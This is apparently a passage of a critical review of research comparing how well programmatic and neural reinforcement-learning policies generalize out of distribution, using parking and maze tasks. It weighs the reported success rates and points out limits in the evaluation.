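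The parking results were mixed. Neural policies succeeded in 86% of training episodes and 18% of episodes with the narrower gap, while programs succeeded in 26% and 16%. The programs' success rate fell much less, but only because it was so low in training. Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 narrow cases and none of the 15 neural policies did, which Rajabpour and colleagues take as a slight advantage for programs. But if every policy of either kind were equally likely to do this, two successes would both be programs 44% of the time.

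In the revised version of the paper, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues go further, writing that neural policies "can match or exceed" the OOD generalization of programs on these benchmarks. They argue that a type of policy generalizes if it can express a solution that works in the new setting and if training can find that solution. Changing the reward or the inputs affects which solution training finds. Their evidence is limited because they judged their changes on the same new tracks and grids as the earlier studies and did not hold out another shifted set for the final results.

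They also propose a maze task that should give programs a real advantage. The maze has so few walls that an agent cannot solve it by following one and has to remember where it has been. A language model that wrote and revised programs found a standard search algorithm, which solved mazes of 20 by 20 and 100 by 100 cells. A neural policy with memory scored 0.09 on the small mazes and 0.11 on the large ones. But the program came from a single run, and its algorithm assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells. The neural policy also failed on the small mazes, so the comparison shows that the task was hard for it to learn, but gives no evidence about how well a neural policy would generalize after learning the task.
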